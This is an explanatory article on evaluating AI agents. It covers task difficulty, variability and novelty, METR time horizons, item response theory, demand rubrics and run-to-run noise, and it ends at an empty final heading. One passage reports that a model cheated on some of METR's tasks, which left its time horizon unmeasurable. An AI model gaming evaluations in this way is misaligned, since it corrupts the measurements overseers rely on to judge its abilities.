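# Evaluating AI systems on unforeseen situations and on hard but known tasks

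## Hard tasks, varied tasks and unforeseen situations

Developers, governments and independent groups test AI systems with capability evaluations, which measure how well a system performs tasks, and safety evaluations, which look for dangerous abilities or behaviour. Many of these tests produce a single score, the share of tasks the system completed. This score doesn't show why the system failed the other tasks. A system may fail because a task is too hard for it, or it may fail an easy task because the situation differs from what the system was prepared for or what its testers expected.

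An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or command line and reacting to the results. Suppose someone gives an agent an encrypted file and asks for the message inside. The request is complete, the file is intact, and anyone can check the answer quickly. The agent tries one method after another, but none works.

Suppose the same agent adds up sales figures every week and saves a report in a folder called /workspace. One week, an administrator changes the folder's settings so that programs can read its files but not add new ones. The agent tries to save the report, gets an error message, tries again and stops. The arithmetic was no harder than usual, and a single command might have made the folder writable again. Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) use the read-only folder as an example in *When Successful Strategies Fail*. They altered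 ordinary computer tasks in this way and found that a model's score on the original tasks was a poor guide to its score on the altered ones.

### How researchers test an agent

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. In a fixed benchmark, the designers choose both the tasks and the rule in advance. *Good Benchmarks* (Bercovich, 2026) discusses one fixed benchmark, Terminal-Bench, in which an agent types commands into a computer. The benchmark's contributors spent thousands of hours writing and reviewing the tasks.

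Singh and colleagues split a task of this kind into an instruction *I*, an environment *E* (the files, programs and settings that the agent works with) and a grader *G* (a program that checks the result). The harness is the software that gives the model tools and memory and passes its actions to the environment. A model can do better in one harness than in another, so they used the same harness for all seven models they compared.

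The usual score is pass@1, the share of tasks solved on a single attempt. An agent that gets one try at each of 100 tasks and solves 60 has a pass@1 of 60%. Chance affects any single run, so researchers often repeat each task and average the results.

Training data is the material a model learned from, including text, code and sometimes records of earlier attempts at tasks. An agent's assumptions come largely from this data. For example, most working folders accept new files, so an agent acts as if the one it is using will too. Training data also affects how hard a task is for a model, because a problem that would stump a newcomer may be easy for a model trained on a very similar one. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026), which estimates how hard a task is before any agent tries it, treats familiarity as one possible explanation when a task proves much easier than predicted.

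### Difficulty, variability, novelty and the unforeseen

Difficulty is how much ability a task demands when its goal and conditions are as expected. Variability is how much the cases of one kind of task differ from each other, including how often exceptions occur, so it applies only to a collection of tasks.

A pianist who plays the same demanding sonata every night has difficult work with very little variability. A hotel receptionist's work is easier but more varied. One guest has lost a key, the next wants a taxi at four in the morning, and a third has a parcel that went to the wrong hotel. Few of these requests take much skill, but the receptionist cannot handle them all with one routine.

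A feature of a situation is novel to a particular system if it breaks an assumption that system holds. The read-only folder is novel to an agent that assumes it has write access, but not to one that checks a folder's settings before every save. Singh and colleagues study novelty in which the instruction *I* and the grader *G* stay the same, while the environment *E* becomes a changed environment *E′* where an assumption behind some earlier successful attempt no longer holds. They also require that the altered task remain solvable. The sales report shows that novelty has little to do with difficulty, since someone who knows about the folder finds the job almost as easy as before.

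An unforeseen situation is one that the people who built or tested the system did not anticipate. Whether a situation is unforeseen depends on what those people thought of, which is separate from whether it is novel to the system. When researchers deliberately make a folder read-only, the situation is novel to the agent, but the researchers foresaw it. Conversely, the testers of an invoice-reading system may never have thought about invoices in Welsh, but the system may read them well because nothing in how it works depended on the language being English.

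### Where the distinction comes from

In the 1960s, sociologists who studied organisations separated variability from something close to difficulty. Charles Perrow's *A Framework for the Comparative Analysis of Organizations* (1967) proposed comparing organisations by the work they do on their raw material, which might be iron ore or people. One aspect of that work is the number of exceptions, meaning cases that the usual routine does not fit. The other is how workers search for a way to handle an exception. The search is analysable if a logical, known method leads to an answer; otherwise, workers rely on experience and guesswork. Perrow held that these two aspects vary independently, which gives four types of work.

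| | A known method resolves exceptions | No known method resolves exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| **Few exceptions** | Routine, such as mass production | Craft, such as teaching in most schools |
| **Many exceptions** | Engineering, such as making heavy equipment | Nonroutine, such as scientific research |

The examples come from Keel's *Notes from Chapter 19*, university course notes on a textbook by Rudi Volti. On a production line, one item is much like the next, and workers can consult a manual when a machine jams. A maker of heavy equipment may get a different order from every customer, but its engineers can calculate what each one needs. Keel classes this work as engineering, along with medical practice. A research laboratory's problems also differ, but its researchers can't look up how to solve them.

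Classifying teaching as a craft assumes that pupils present few exceptions, and plenty of teachers would disagree. *Task Conceptions and Work Arrangements*, by Scott, Dornbusch and colleagues, argued that such disagreements are systematic. Drawing on some early empirical studies, it suggested that the closer people are to the work, the more variability they see in it. A classroom teacher attends to what makes each pupil different, while an administrator needs a whole year group to move up together and so attends to what the pupils share. Self-interest also affects these views, because varied work is an argument for leaving decisions to the teacher and uniform work is an argument for central rules. Describing a job as "routine" before giving it to an AI agent is the same kind of judgement, and the people who do the job may know of exceptions that the test designer has never seen.

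Van de Ven and Delbecq (1974), in *A Task Contingent Model Of Work-Unit Structure*, described work by two measures, "task difficulty" and "task variability". They wanted to explain why teams inside one large organisation are structured differently, and sorted the possible structures into three modes: systematized, service and group. In data from 120 work units in a government employment-security agency, units with different structures differed in the difficulty and variability of their tasks, as the model predicted.

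Ten years later, Drazin and Van de Ven (1984), in *An Examination of Alternative Forms of Fit in Contingency Theory*, combined difficulty and variability into a single measure, "task uncertainty", and studied 629 employment-security units in California and Wisconsin. Units with higher task uncertainty relied less on standard procedures and needed more expertise from their staff. The researchers also took the most efficient units at low, medium and high uncertainty as models, and measured how far every other unit departed from the model for its level. Units further from their model tended to be less efficient, with a correlation of −0.25, a modest relationship that accounts for about 6% of the variation. However, an office with hard but uniform cases and an office with easy but varied ones could both score in the middle of the combined scale, so the results cannot show whether units needed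 expert staff because of difficulty or variability.

There was some reason to combine the two aspects. For *A Framework for a Comparative Analysis of Library Work* (1974), Lynch surveyed the staff of fifteen departments in three academic libraries, using questions based on Perrow's theory. Lynch analysed 384 questionnaires with factor analysis, a statistical method that groups questions whose answers rise and fall together. Questions about exceptions, such as how often the same kinds of problem come up, formed one group, and questions about how staff search for solutions formed another. When Lynch then analysed the groups, both fell under a single broader factor, together with a group about how much a worker needs to know. The two aspects were therefore distinguishable but tended to go together.

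That is weak evidence that they are one thing. The combined scale had a reliability of only 0.55, where 1 means perfectly consistent answers. In the questions about search, Lynch also asked whether decisions and search procedures differ from one day to the next, which is close to asking about variability, but did not ask whether a known method exists. And a set of library departments may contain few jobs that are hard and uniform, or easy and varied, in which case the two would be correlated there but not elsewhere.

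Perrow's terms do not exactly match the ones defined above. His count of exceptions measures variability. His question about known methods overlaps with difficulty but is narrower, since a task with a known method can still be hard. Everyone who finished school knows a method for multiplying two twenty-digit numbers, but hardly anyone can do it in their head. Neither of his dimensions is novelty. A repair shop meets exceptions all day and is organised to handle them, so an exception need not break any assumption that the shop relies on.

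### What counts as hard in current benchmarks

Benchmark designers disagree about how much of this counts as "difficulty". Bercovich wants tasks that are hard for a good reason, with unambiguous instructions and an environment that behaves the same way over time and on any adequate computer. Designers keep the environment stable by fixing the version of every program a task uses and avoiding live internet services. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (2026) similarly advises that difficulty should generally come from the problem and not from the environment. A good reason for this is that if the environment changes, nobody can tell whether a score changed because of the agent or because of a software update. But agents encounter software updates at work, and a benchmark that removes them doesn't show how an agent will respond to them.

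*OmniaBench* (2026), a benchmark for general-purpose agents, defines difficulty differently. Its eight "difficulty factors" include long documents and large bodies of structured data, as well as ambiguous requirements, inconsistent information and changing dependencies. The benchmark separates these factors to allow detailed error analysis, but it still classes a task as difficult whether the agent has to follow a long argument or notice a changed dependency.

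The disagreement is sharpest over missing information. When a task seems to leave something out, Bercovich adds the disputed fact to the instruction and runs the task again. If the task goes from very hard to very easy, Bercovich considers it weak, because it only tested whether the agent happened to know that fact. Singh and colleagues run nearly the same comparison, telling the agent what has changed in the environment and measuring how much of its lost performance comes back. But they treat a large recovery as a finding about the agent, because it shows that the agent could do the work once it knew about the change but often failed without being told.

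Both readings can be right, depending on whether the agent had a way to find out. An agent that gets an error from a folder can discover the cause by inspecting the folder's settings. This task tests something that a person would want from an assistant, though it is a different ability from breaking a code. If an agent has to guess which of two date formats the task's author had in mind, and nothing on the computer shows which one is right, the task is badly written.

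### Three questions for evaluation

One reason for an evaluation to report difficulty, variability and novelty separately is that the remedies differ. If an agent fails because the work is too hard, its owner can look for a more capable model or give the job to a specialist. If it fails on rare kinds of case, the owner needs to know which kinds and how often they occur. If it fails when a folder's settings change, a more capable model may or may not help. The argument against separate scores is that they take more effort to produce, which is worthwhile only if people can learn something from them that they couldn't learn from one score.

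Of these quantities, difficulty looks the easiest to measure, since testers can compare how often people or models solve each task, but familiarity distorts the comparison. To measure variability, testers need a fair sample of real cases, including exceptions too rare to appear in a small sample. Novelty depends on a particular system's assumptions, which nobody writes down in advance. Testers cannot list situations that nobody involved foresaw, but they can still watch what a system does under conditions they did not choose.

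Evaluators can rely on fixed procedures or on expert judgement. A fixed procedure is a checklist, formula or set of rules written before the case arises. Expert judgement is an assessment by someone with relevant experience that a written rule does not fully determine. Fixed procedures take little effort to repeat, and two people who follow the same one should get much the same answer. But a checklist covers only what its writers thought of, while an experienced reviewer who reads through everything an agent did may notice a problem that nobody had listed. However, experience makes judgement trustworthy only under certain conditions, and a situation that is also new to the expert may not meet them.

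## How task difficulty is measured

A measure of task difficulty should let testers who know a system's ability estimate how often it will succeed at a task before they test it. A system's failure rate is not enough, because it depends on the system as much as on the task. A problem that one model fails nine times in ten may be trivial for a model released six months later. Researchers have instead timed people on the same tasks, compared the results of many systems, rated the abilities each task requires, and tried to predict difficulty from a task's description.

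### Timing people

METR, a research nonprofit, measures a task's difficulty by how long a human expert takes to complete it. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays specialists in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to complete each task as quickly as they can. The specialists generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. METR then takes the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. For two people, this is the square root of the product of their times, so one hour and four hours average to two hours. For tasks without reliable timings, METR uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks.

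Each agent attempts each task six times. METR then fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success, *P*, to the human time, *t*:

*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*k*(log *h* − log *t*)))

Here exp(*x*) is *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*, *k* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon. Because of the logarithm, going from one hour to two changes the inner bracket by the same amount as going from ten to twenty. When *t* equals *h*, the inner bracket is zero and *P* is 1/(1 + 1), or 50%. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which it reads off the same curve.

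An agent with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a person two hours. The two hours are the person's time, not the agent's, and an agent that succeeds is typically several times faster.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the horizons in METR's data file as it stood in October 2026. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals.

| Model and developer | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
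|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes (24–109) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (Anthropic) | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) |

A model's two horizons determine its curve. For the early Mythos Preview, *k* is about 0.8 with natural logarithms, so the curve predicts 91% success on one-hour tasks and 34% on forty-hour tasks. The forty-hour prediction rests on very little data, since only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite take people 16 hours or longer.

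The intervals are wide for the same reason. To find where an agent's success drops to 50%, METR needs many tasks that the agent fails. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left METR without a firm upper bound, as Lee (2026) explained in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. METR now labels all measurements above 16 hours unreliable. The human times are also least reliable for long tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite, it had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues described the abilities that matter for AI research as "getting harder to measure" in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

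Cheating can make the measure useless. In June 2026, METR could not settle on a time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model had cheated on some tasks. According to Metavert, the estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted those runs as failures, 71 hours if it left them out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes.

The time a task takes people is only a loose guide to how hard it is for an AI system, even in the middle of the range, where tasks are plentiful. By METR's measure, tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours are about equally hard, but they clearly were not for GPT-5, which had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. It succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

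### Item response theory

Psychologists who design tests for people have a way to estimate difficulty without timing anyone. Item response theory infers it from the pattern of who solves what. In a common version, the chance that a system solves a task is

*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

θ (theta) is the system's ability and *b* is the task's difficulty, both on the same scale. The task's discrimination, *a*, determines how sharply the task separates systems with θ just below *b* from those with θ just above it.

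Suppose a system with an ability of 1 faces two tasks, each with a discrimination of 1. Sorting a folder of invoices has a difficulty of 0, so θ − *b* is 1 and the chance of success is 1/(1 + 0.37), or 73%. Tracing an intermittent fault has a difficulty of 2, so θ − *b* is −1 and the chance is 1/(1 + 2.72), or 27%. If both tasks had a discrimination of 2, the chances would be 88% and 12%.

METR's curve has the same form, with the logarithm of the time humans take in place of *b* and the logarithm of the horizon in place of θ. Its steepness depends on the agent instead of the task.

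Researchers estimate θ and *b* from a grid of test results, with a row for each system and a column for each task. Each cell holds a 1 for a success or a 0 for a failure, and is blank if nobody ran the test. A program searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the grid. Predictions depend only on the difference between θ and *b*, so adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty would not change them. Researchers usually fix the scale by setting the average ability to zero. A difficulty of 2 therefore means only that the task is hard for this group of systems.

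*Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* applies the simplest version, with *a* fixed at 1, to 497 agents (each a model together with its harness) and 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks. For a randomly chosen pair of one successful and one failed attempt, the fitted formula gives the successful attempt the higher chance of success 94% of the time. This is a close fit, but it is measured on the same results used to fit the formula.

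A close fit doesn't show what makes a task hard. The fitted difficulty reflects everything about the task that affects success, including a strict grader, a missing file, or a solution that appeared in the models' training data. A broken task that nobody can solve gets a high *b*, just as a deep mathematical problem does. This form of the theory also gives each system a single ability, θ, which can't represent that one model is good at law and poor at arithmetic while another is the reverse.

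### Why people and AI systems find different tasks hard

Researchers can use item response theory to estimate how difficult a task is for AI systems without using the time it takes people, and then compare the two. Fithian (2026) made this comparison in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. METR assumes that difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Fithian fitted a flexible curve instead and found it nearly flat between two and 30 minutes, meaning that tasks in this range that take people longer are barely harder for the AI systems. Raising a time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

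The data behind *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* cover more benchmarks and support the same conclusion. For tasks with known human times, the rank correlation between human time and the estimate based on AI difficulty was about 0.42. A value of 1 would mean the two measures ranked the tasks in the same order, and 0 would mean their rankings were unrelated.

Part of the reason is that programmers spend time looking things up, typing, running the code and correcting it, whereas METR observes that agents often write the code in one go and need to look up less. A job that takes a person half an hour because it involves a lot of typing may be no harder for an agent than one that takes five minutes. But writing faster is not enough to complete METR's typical task of several hours. Such a task might involve a complex system in which each repair exposes another fault, which makes sense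 only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) note in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* that language models may solve very challenging college-level mathematics and still struggle with some basic arithmetic. The researchers therefore stopped treating difficulty as a single number.

### Rating what a task demands

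In work published in *Nature* in April 2026, Zhou and colleagues wrote 18 rubrics, or scoring guides, for rating how demanding a question is, each covering one kind of demand. Eleven of the rubrics cover abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover branches of knowledge. The other two, atypicality and volume, cover features that can make a question harder without requiring more ability or knowledge. Their set of rated questions is called ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels".

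Each rubric describes levels from 0, meaning no demand, up to "5 or above", with three sample questions for each level. In a well-known psychological test, for example, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the test-taker has to say where Sally will look for it. This question might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A language model applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, producing 289,944 ratings, and the researchers checked how well its ratings matched those of human raters.

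The 18 ratings of a question make up its demand profile. To build a matching ability profile for a system, testers run it on the whole set of questions, plot its success rate against the level of demand on each scale, and estimate its ability from each curve. They can then compare the two profiles to predict whether the system will succeed on a question. In an illustration with four scales, a system has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question makes demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. Testers would predict failure because the question demands 4 on the second scale and the system has only 2. A single difficulty score would not reveal this reason.

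To make more accurate predictions, the researchers trained assessors, small statistical models that use a question's demand levels to estimate how likely a particular system is to answer correctly. They tested the approach on 15 language models. The assessors predicted success on individual questions better than predictors based on numerical summaries of the question's text or on a fine-tuned language model. Their advantage was greatest on tasks and benchmarks that were absent from the training data, probably because level 4 in logical reasoning means much the same in any benchmark, while patterns of wording are often specific to one.

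An average score is far less useful for this purpose. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, scored 79.8% on a set of problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Zhou and colleagues point out that this figure can't be used to predict which problems the model will get wrong, even when some are known to be very easy and others very hard.

The profiles can also help an owner decide how to fix a system that keeps failing. Among the models in the study, knowledge depended mostly on model size, while models that reason at length before answering did better on logic and quantitative reasoning. A larger model is therefore more likely to help with gaps in knowledge, and a model that reasons for longer with errors in logic or quantitative reasoning.

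Atypicality, which runs from common to unique, is the scale that comes closest to measuring how unusual a task is. It is meant to detect contamination, which happens when a question, or one very like it, appeared in a model's training data. A model may answer a famous puzzle from memory, which makes its reasoning look stronger than it is. A model is less likely to do this on tasks rated high on the scale.

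A question's atypicality rating is the same for every system, so it does not measure novelty. A rater would give the weekly sales report request a low atypicality score, because adding up figures and saving a file are among the most common computer tasks. The score would stay low even if an administrator had made the folder read-only overnight, because the wording of the request would be the same.

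Volume applies to questions that bundle many small ones together. If an exercise contains ten simple additions and counts as correct only if all ten are right, a system that gets each one right 95% of the time will pass about 60% of the time. The additions are no harder together than alone, but each is another chance to make a mistake. METR excludes such bundles by definition, and counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

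A nineteenth scale, unguessability, runs from 0 to 100 and accounts for lucky guesses. A multiple-choice question scores lower than an open-ended question because a system can pick the right answer without knowing it.

### Predicting difficulty before any run

Testers who use ADeLe can rate a new question without running any system on it, but they still have to run each system once on the set of rated questions. With agents, running the tests takes most of the computation. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* gives the example of a benchmark with 100 tasks. Running each task ten times, at 100,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per run, takes 100 million tokens, while estimating the difficulties from the task descriptions takes about four million.

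The method begins with a description of the task, the environment and the actions open to the agent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads the description and writes out its reasoning about the task. A smaller model then processes this reasoning, and at each token a program records how uncertain the smaller model is about what comes next. The measure of uncertainty is entropy:

*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*

The sum runs over the possible next tokens, and *p* is the probability the model assigns to each. *H* is 0 when one token has probability 1, and about 0.69 when two tokens each have probability 0.5. The researchers combined entropy readings from five small models with other information, such as the length of the description and which benchmark the task came from. They then used regression to relate these features to the difficulties already fitted with item response theory.

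The predictions are useful but rough. The rank correlation between predicted and fitted difficulty was 0.40 for new tasks from benchmarks already in the data and 0.23 for tasks from benchmarks that were not. Predictions based only on the length of the task description gave about 0.1 in both cases. In a similar test, the method identified the harder of two tasks from the same benchmark 68% of the time when that benchmark was in the data and 60% when it was not, compared with 50% for random guessing. A designer with an established benchmark could use such predictions to choose which new tasks to try first, but they are a weak basis for judging a whole new benchmark.

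Earlier work had evaluated predictions of this kind with the AUC, a statistic that makes them look better. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher predicted score than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing would give 0.5. The predicted score depends on the agent's ability as well as the task's difficulty, so more able agents get higher scores even if the difficulty predictions are poor. When the researchers gave every task the same difficulty, the AUC was still 0.715. When they gave each task the average difficulty for its benchmark, the AUC rose to 0.806, although such a predictor cannot distinguish between tasks within a benchmark.

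Once agents have run the tasks, a designer can calculate each task's residual, which is its observed difficulty minus its predicted difficulty. A large positive residual means that the task was harder than its description suggested, possibly because it is broken. A negative residual means that it was easier, perhaps because the models had been trained on it.

The researchers illustrated this with two tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs that OpenAI had audited. The audit had found that the instructions for one task left out necessary information. That task's predicted difficulty was 0.05, almost exactly average for the benchmark, but its observed difficulty was 1.46, a residual of +1.41, and agents solved it only 9% of the time. OpenAI had discussed the other task as an example of contamination. Its predicted difficulty was also 0.05, but its observed difficulty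 was −0.51, a residual of −0.56, and agents solved it 72% of the time.

Both residuals have the expected sign, but two tasks that auditors had already singled out are a small test. The predictions are also inaccurate enough that many large residuals must come from the predictor rather than the task. Designers can use residuals to decide which tasks to inspect first, but someone still has to examine each task to find out what is wrong with it.

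### When the conditions change

All these estimates assume that the instruction, the environment and the grader stay the same. Suppose the sales report takes a person 30 minutes in an ordinary folder and 32 minutes in a read-only one. For the early Mythos Preview, METR's curve would predict success rates of 94.5% and 94.3%. If an agent gives up at the error message, its true success rate in the read-only folder will be far lower, and no one could have predicted that from the human times.

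Other methods of measuring difficulty have the same weakness. Estimates from item response theory are based on runs in the ordinary folder, so the read-only version is in effect a new task with no difficulty score until several systems have attempted it. A rubric or a prediction made in advance is based on a written description of the task, so it can account for the folder's settings only if someone thought to mention them.

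In practice, many conditions change at once. METR calls its tasks "cleaner" than real work, in that they are self-contained, have clear goals and can be graded by a program. It found that agents did worse on messier tasks. *Against the METR graph*, Witkin's critique of the measure, quotes other differences that METR had listed, including that none of the tasks involve other agents and very few penalize mistakes.

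The news article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports success rates that OpenAI published for its own researchers' work. In the latest figures, its agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam used such data to put the 80% horizon at about nine minutes for work inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Horizons projected from benchmark scores were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

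Part of that gap arises because METR's times are those of a skilled newcomer, such as a freelance contractor. Someone who knows the field may be up to ten times as fast, by an estimate that Naam cites. Correcting for the full tenfold difference would still leave a factor of three or four. Some of this may come from the projections, which extend METR's curve to models that METR had not measured. The rest would come from less tidy working conditions, and the data do not show which conditions matter most. In a smaller trial, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for its employees, including the two models that lead its general index of AI capabilities.

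The agents' success rate inside OpenAI also depended on the kind of work. It was 79% for monitoring the training of a model, but only 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models. OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed what they hand over as the agents improved. The overall rate can therefore change because the mix of tasks changed, even if the agents are no better or worse at any one task.

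## How variability is measured, including cases not yet seen

If the mix of tasks can change a success rate, testers need to know how much the tasks differ. One good sales report is strong evidence that next week's will be good if every week looks the same, but weaker evidence if the regions, currencies and gaps in the data change from week to week. Testers can measure the differences among cases they have collected. They can also estimate how often kinds of cases they have never seen will appear, but the estimate holds only while conditions stay much the same.

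### Repeated attempts at the same task

An agent may succeed at a task in one run and fail in another with the same instruction, files and grader. Language models usually choose each token partly at random, and a small difference early in a run can lead to a different plan. Testers have to measure this run-to-run noise as well, because it can make cases look more different than they are. It is not variability as defined above, since it occurs within a single case.

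Suppose one agent has a 50% chance of success on every task in a set, while another always succeeds on half of the tasks and always fails on the rest. If each agent attempts each task once, both score about 50%, and only repeated attempts reveal the difference. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, writes the total variance, a measure of spread, as a sum:

total variance = variance between tasks + run-to-run variance

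If an agent's chance of success on a task is *p*, the run-to-run variance on that task is *p*(1 − *p*), which testers average over all the tasks. The variance between tasks is the variance of *p* across them. An agent with an even chance on every task has a total variance of 0.25, and so does an agent that always succeeds on half the tasks and always fails on the rest. The first agent's variance is all run-to-run noise, while the second's comes entirely from differences between tasks.

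An agent's score can vary both between tasks and between runs of the same task. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 five times on each of 87 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks. The variance between tasks was 0.143 and the run-to-run variance was 0.040, so differences between tasks accounted for about 78% of the total variance. On most tasks the score hardly changed from run to run, but on a quarter of the tasks it moved between pass, partial credit and fail.

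Pass^*k* measures this kind of unreliability. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) defines it as the chance that *k* attempts at a task all succeed, averaged over tasks. An agent with an 80% chance of succeeding at a task has a 33% chance of succeeding five times in a row. Pass@*k*, by contrast, is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. In Sediqin and colleagues' data, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 24 of the 87 tasks at least once (28%) but only 12 every time (14%), and its average over single attempts was 19%. The 14% figure is the most important one for someone who plans to leave the agent unattended.

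The amount of noise depends a lot on the agent and the tasks. *cua-speedrun* (2026) reports five runs of GPT-6 Astra on 50 tasks that involve operating ordinary desktop software. The model got full credit every time on 42 tasks and never on six, so only two had mixed results. By contrast, in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 five attempts at each of 100 programming tasks in unfamiliar codebases. It fully solved 47 at least once but only nine every time. They had selected tasks that are hard for current models, and the variance, *p*(1 − *p*), is largest when success and failure are equally likely. Full credit also requires the agent to meet every criterion for a task, so one small mistake is enough to lose it.

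Five attempts give only a rough measure of noise. When Sediqin and colleagues reran Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 50 of the tasks, the results varied between pass, partial credit and fail on 46% of them, compared with 25% in the larger set. Each repeat also has to produce a new response. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) asked language models to grade the same answers several times. At first, 99.8% of the repeats were identical because the service relaying the requests was returning stored copies of earlier replies, which could have been mistaken for consistent grading.

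Even an agent with no run-to-run noise has an uncertain score, because testers could have chosen different tasks. In an example from Wang, two models always give the same answers to 100 true-or-false questions, and one gets 50 right while the other gets 52. The model with 52 may be no better, since another set of 100 questions could easily move either score by five. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, with a margin of ±4.7 points for the choice of tasks and only ±1.9 points for run-to-run noise.

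When two models attempt the same tasks, much of the uncertainty from the choice of tasks cancels out, because a task that is hard for one model is often hard for the other. Wang found that run-to-run noise is then usually the larger source of uncertainty. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming questions, two models scoring around 50% must differ by about 11 percentage points before the difference is unlikely to be chance, if testers compare only overall scores. A difference of two to four points is enough if testers compare the models question by question and average over repeated attempts.

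### Different versions of one task

Testers need several cases of the same kind of task to measure variability. Many benchmarks produce them with a template, a task with blanks in it. A template for the sales report might leave blanks for the number of regions, the currency and the position of a missing entry. A program fills in the blanks and calculates the right answer for each version.

*Dynamic Intelligence Assessment* (Tihanyi, Bisztray and colleagues, 2024) uses 150 templates with five versions each and counts the templates for which a model gets all five versions right. *EngTrace* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to engineering calculations, such as the volume of a chemical reactor, using 150 templates with 15 versions each. In some templates, changing a number changes which equation applies. The table gives results for four of the 11 models. The last column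 shows the share of templates each model would fully solve if its errors were spread evenly across all of them, which is its accuracy raised to the 15th power.

| Model | Average accuracy | Templates with all 15 versions solved | Expected if errors fell evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.7% | 86.7% | about 82% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 96.9% | 80.7% | about 62% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 96.9% | 72.0% | about 62% |
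| gpt-oss-20b | 80.8% | 31.3% | about 4% |

Muse Glimmer and GPT-5.4 mini have the same accuracy, but Muse Glimmer's errors are concentrated in fewer templates. Its owner could list the kinds of problem it gets wrong and give those to someone else. GPT-5.4 mini makes occasional mistakes on more kinds of problem, so its owner would have to check more of its work.

Each model attempted each version only once. If a model solved 14 versions of a reactor problem and failed the fifteenth, the numbers in that version may have been harder to work with, or the failure may have been chance. To find out which, testers have to run the versions again. If the model fails the fifteenth version five times out of five and still solves the others, the version is the likely cause. If it fails different versions each time, chance is the better explanation.

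In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran these tests separately on 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each task five times unchanged, and also with five rewordings, with faults in the tools, and with data in a different format. For the unchanged tasks, they calculated consistency as the average of (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the agent's success rate on a task. This is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds 80% of the time, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that fails at everything therefore counts as perfectly consistent, so the measure is useful only alongside the success rate. Consistency was low for all the models, and small models were often as consistent as large ones. Most models coped well with the tool faults and changed formats, but they differed substantially in how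 well they handled rewordings.

A program can fill in a template millions of times, so a benchmark can have many questions but give much less information than their number suggests. In *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026) generated 30,000 school mathematics questions from 100 templates, with 20 versions of each in 15 languages. They found that the number of templates, not the number of versions, limits the precision of the results. Versions of one template share most of what makes it easy or hard, so a twenty-first version adds little information about how a model would do on a different problem.

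A random selection of versions can also miss the hardest ones. Mondorf, Bell and colleagues searched for these in *LPDS* (2026) by changing one blank at a time and keeping the changes that made a model's written answer most unusual compared with its answers to versions it had solved. Performance fell by up to five times as much on the versions they found as on randomly chosen ones. The tests used older open models, so the size of the drop may not apply to current ones. This kind of search shows how badly a model can do, but it doesn't measure how often users will meet such versions.

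Random selection and search can vary only the blanks that the template's designer thought of. ICLR Blogposts' *The Illusion of Mastery* gives the example of a computer game with five adjustable features, such as the number of monsters, and ten settings for each. The game has 100,000 possible versions, but they differ only in those five features. Similarly, a sales report template with blanks for regions and currencies will never produce a case with a read-only folder.

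### How well a score separates systems

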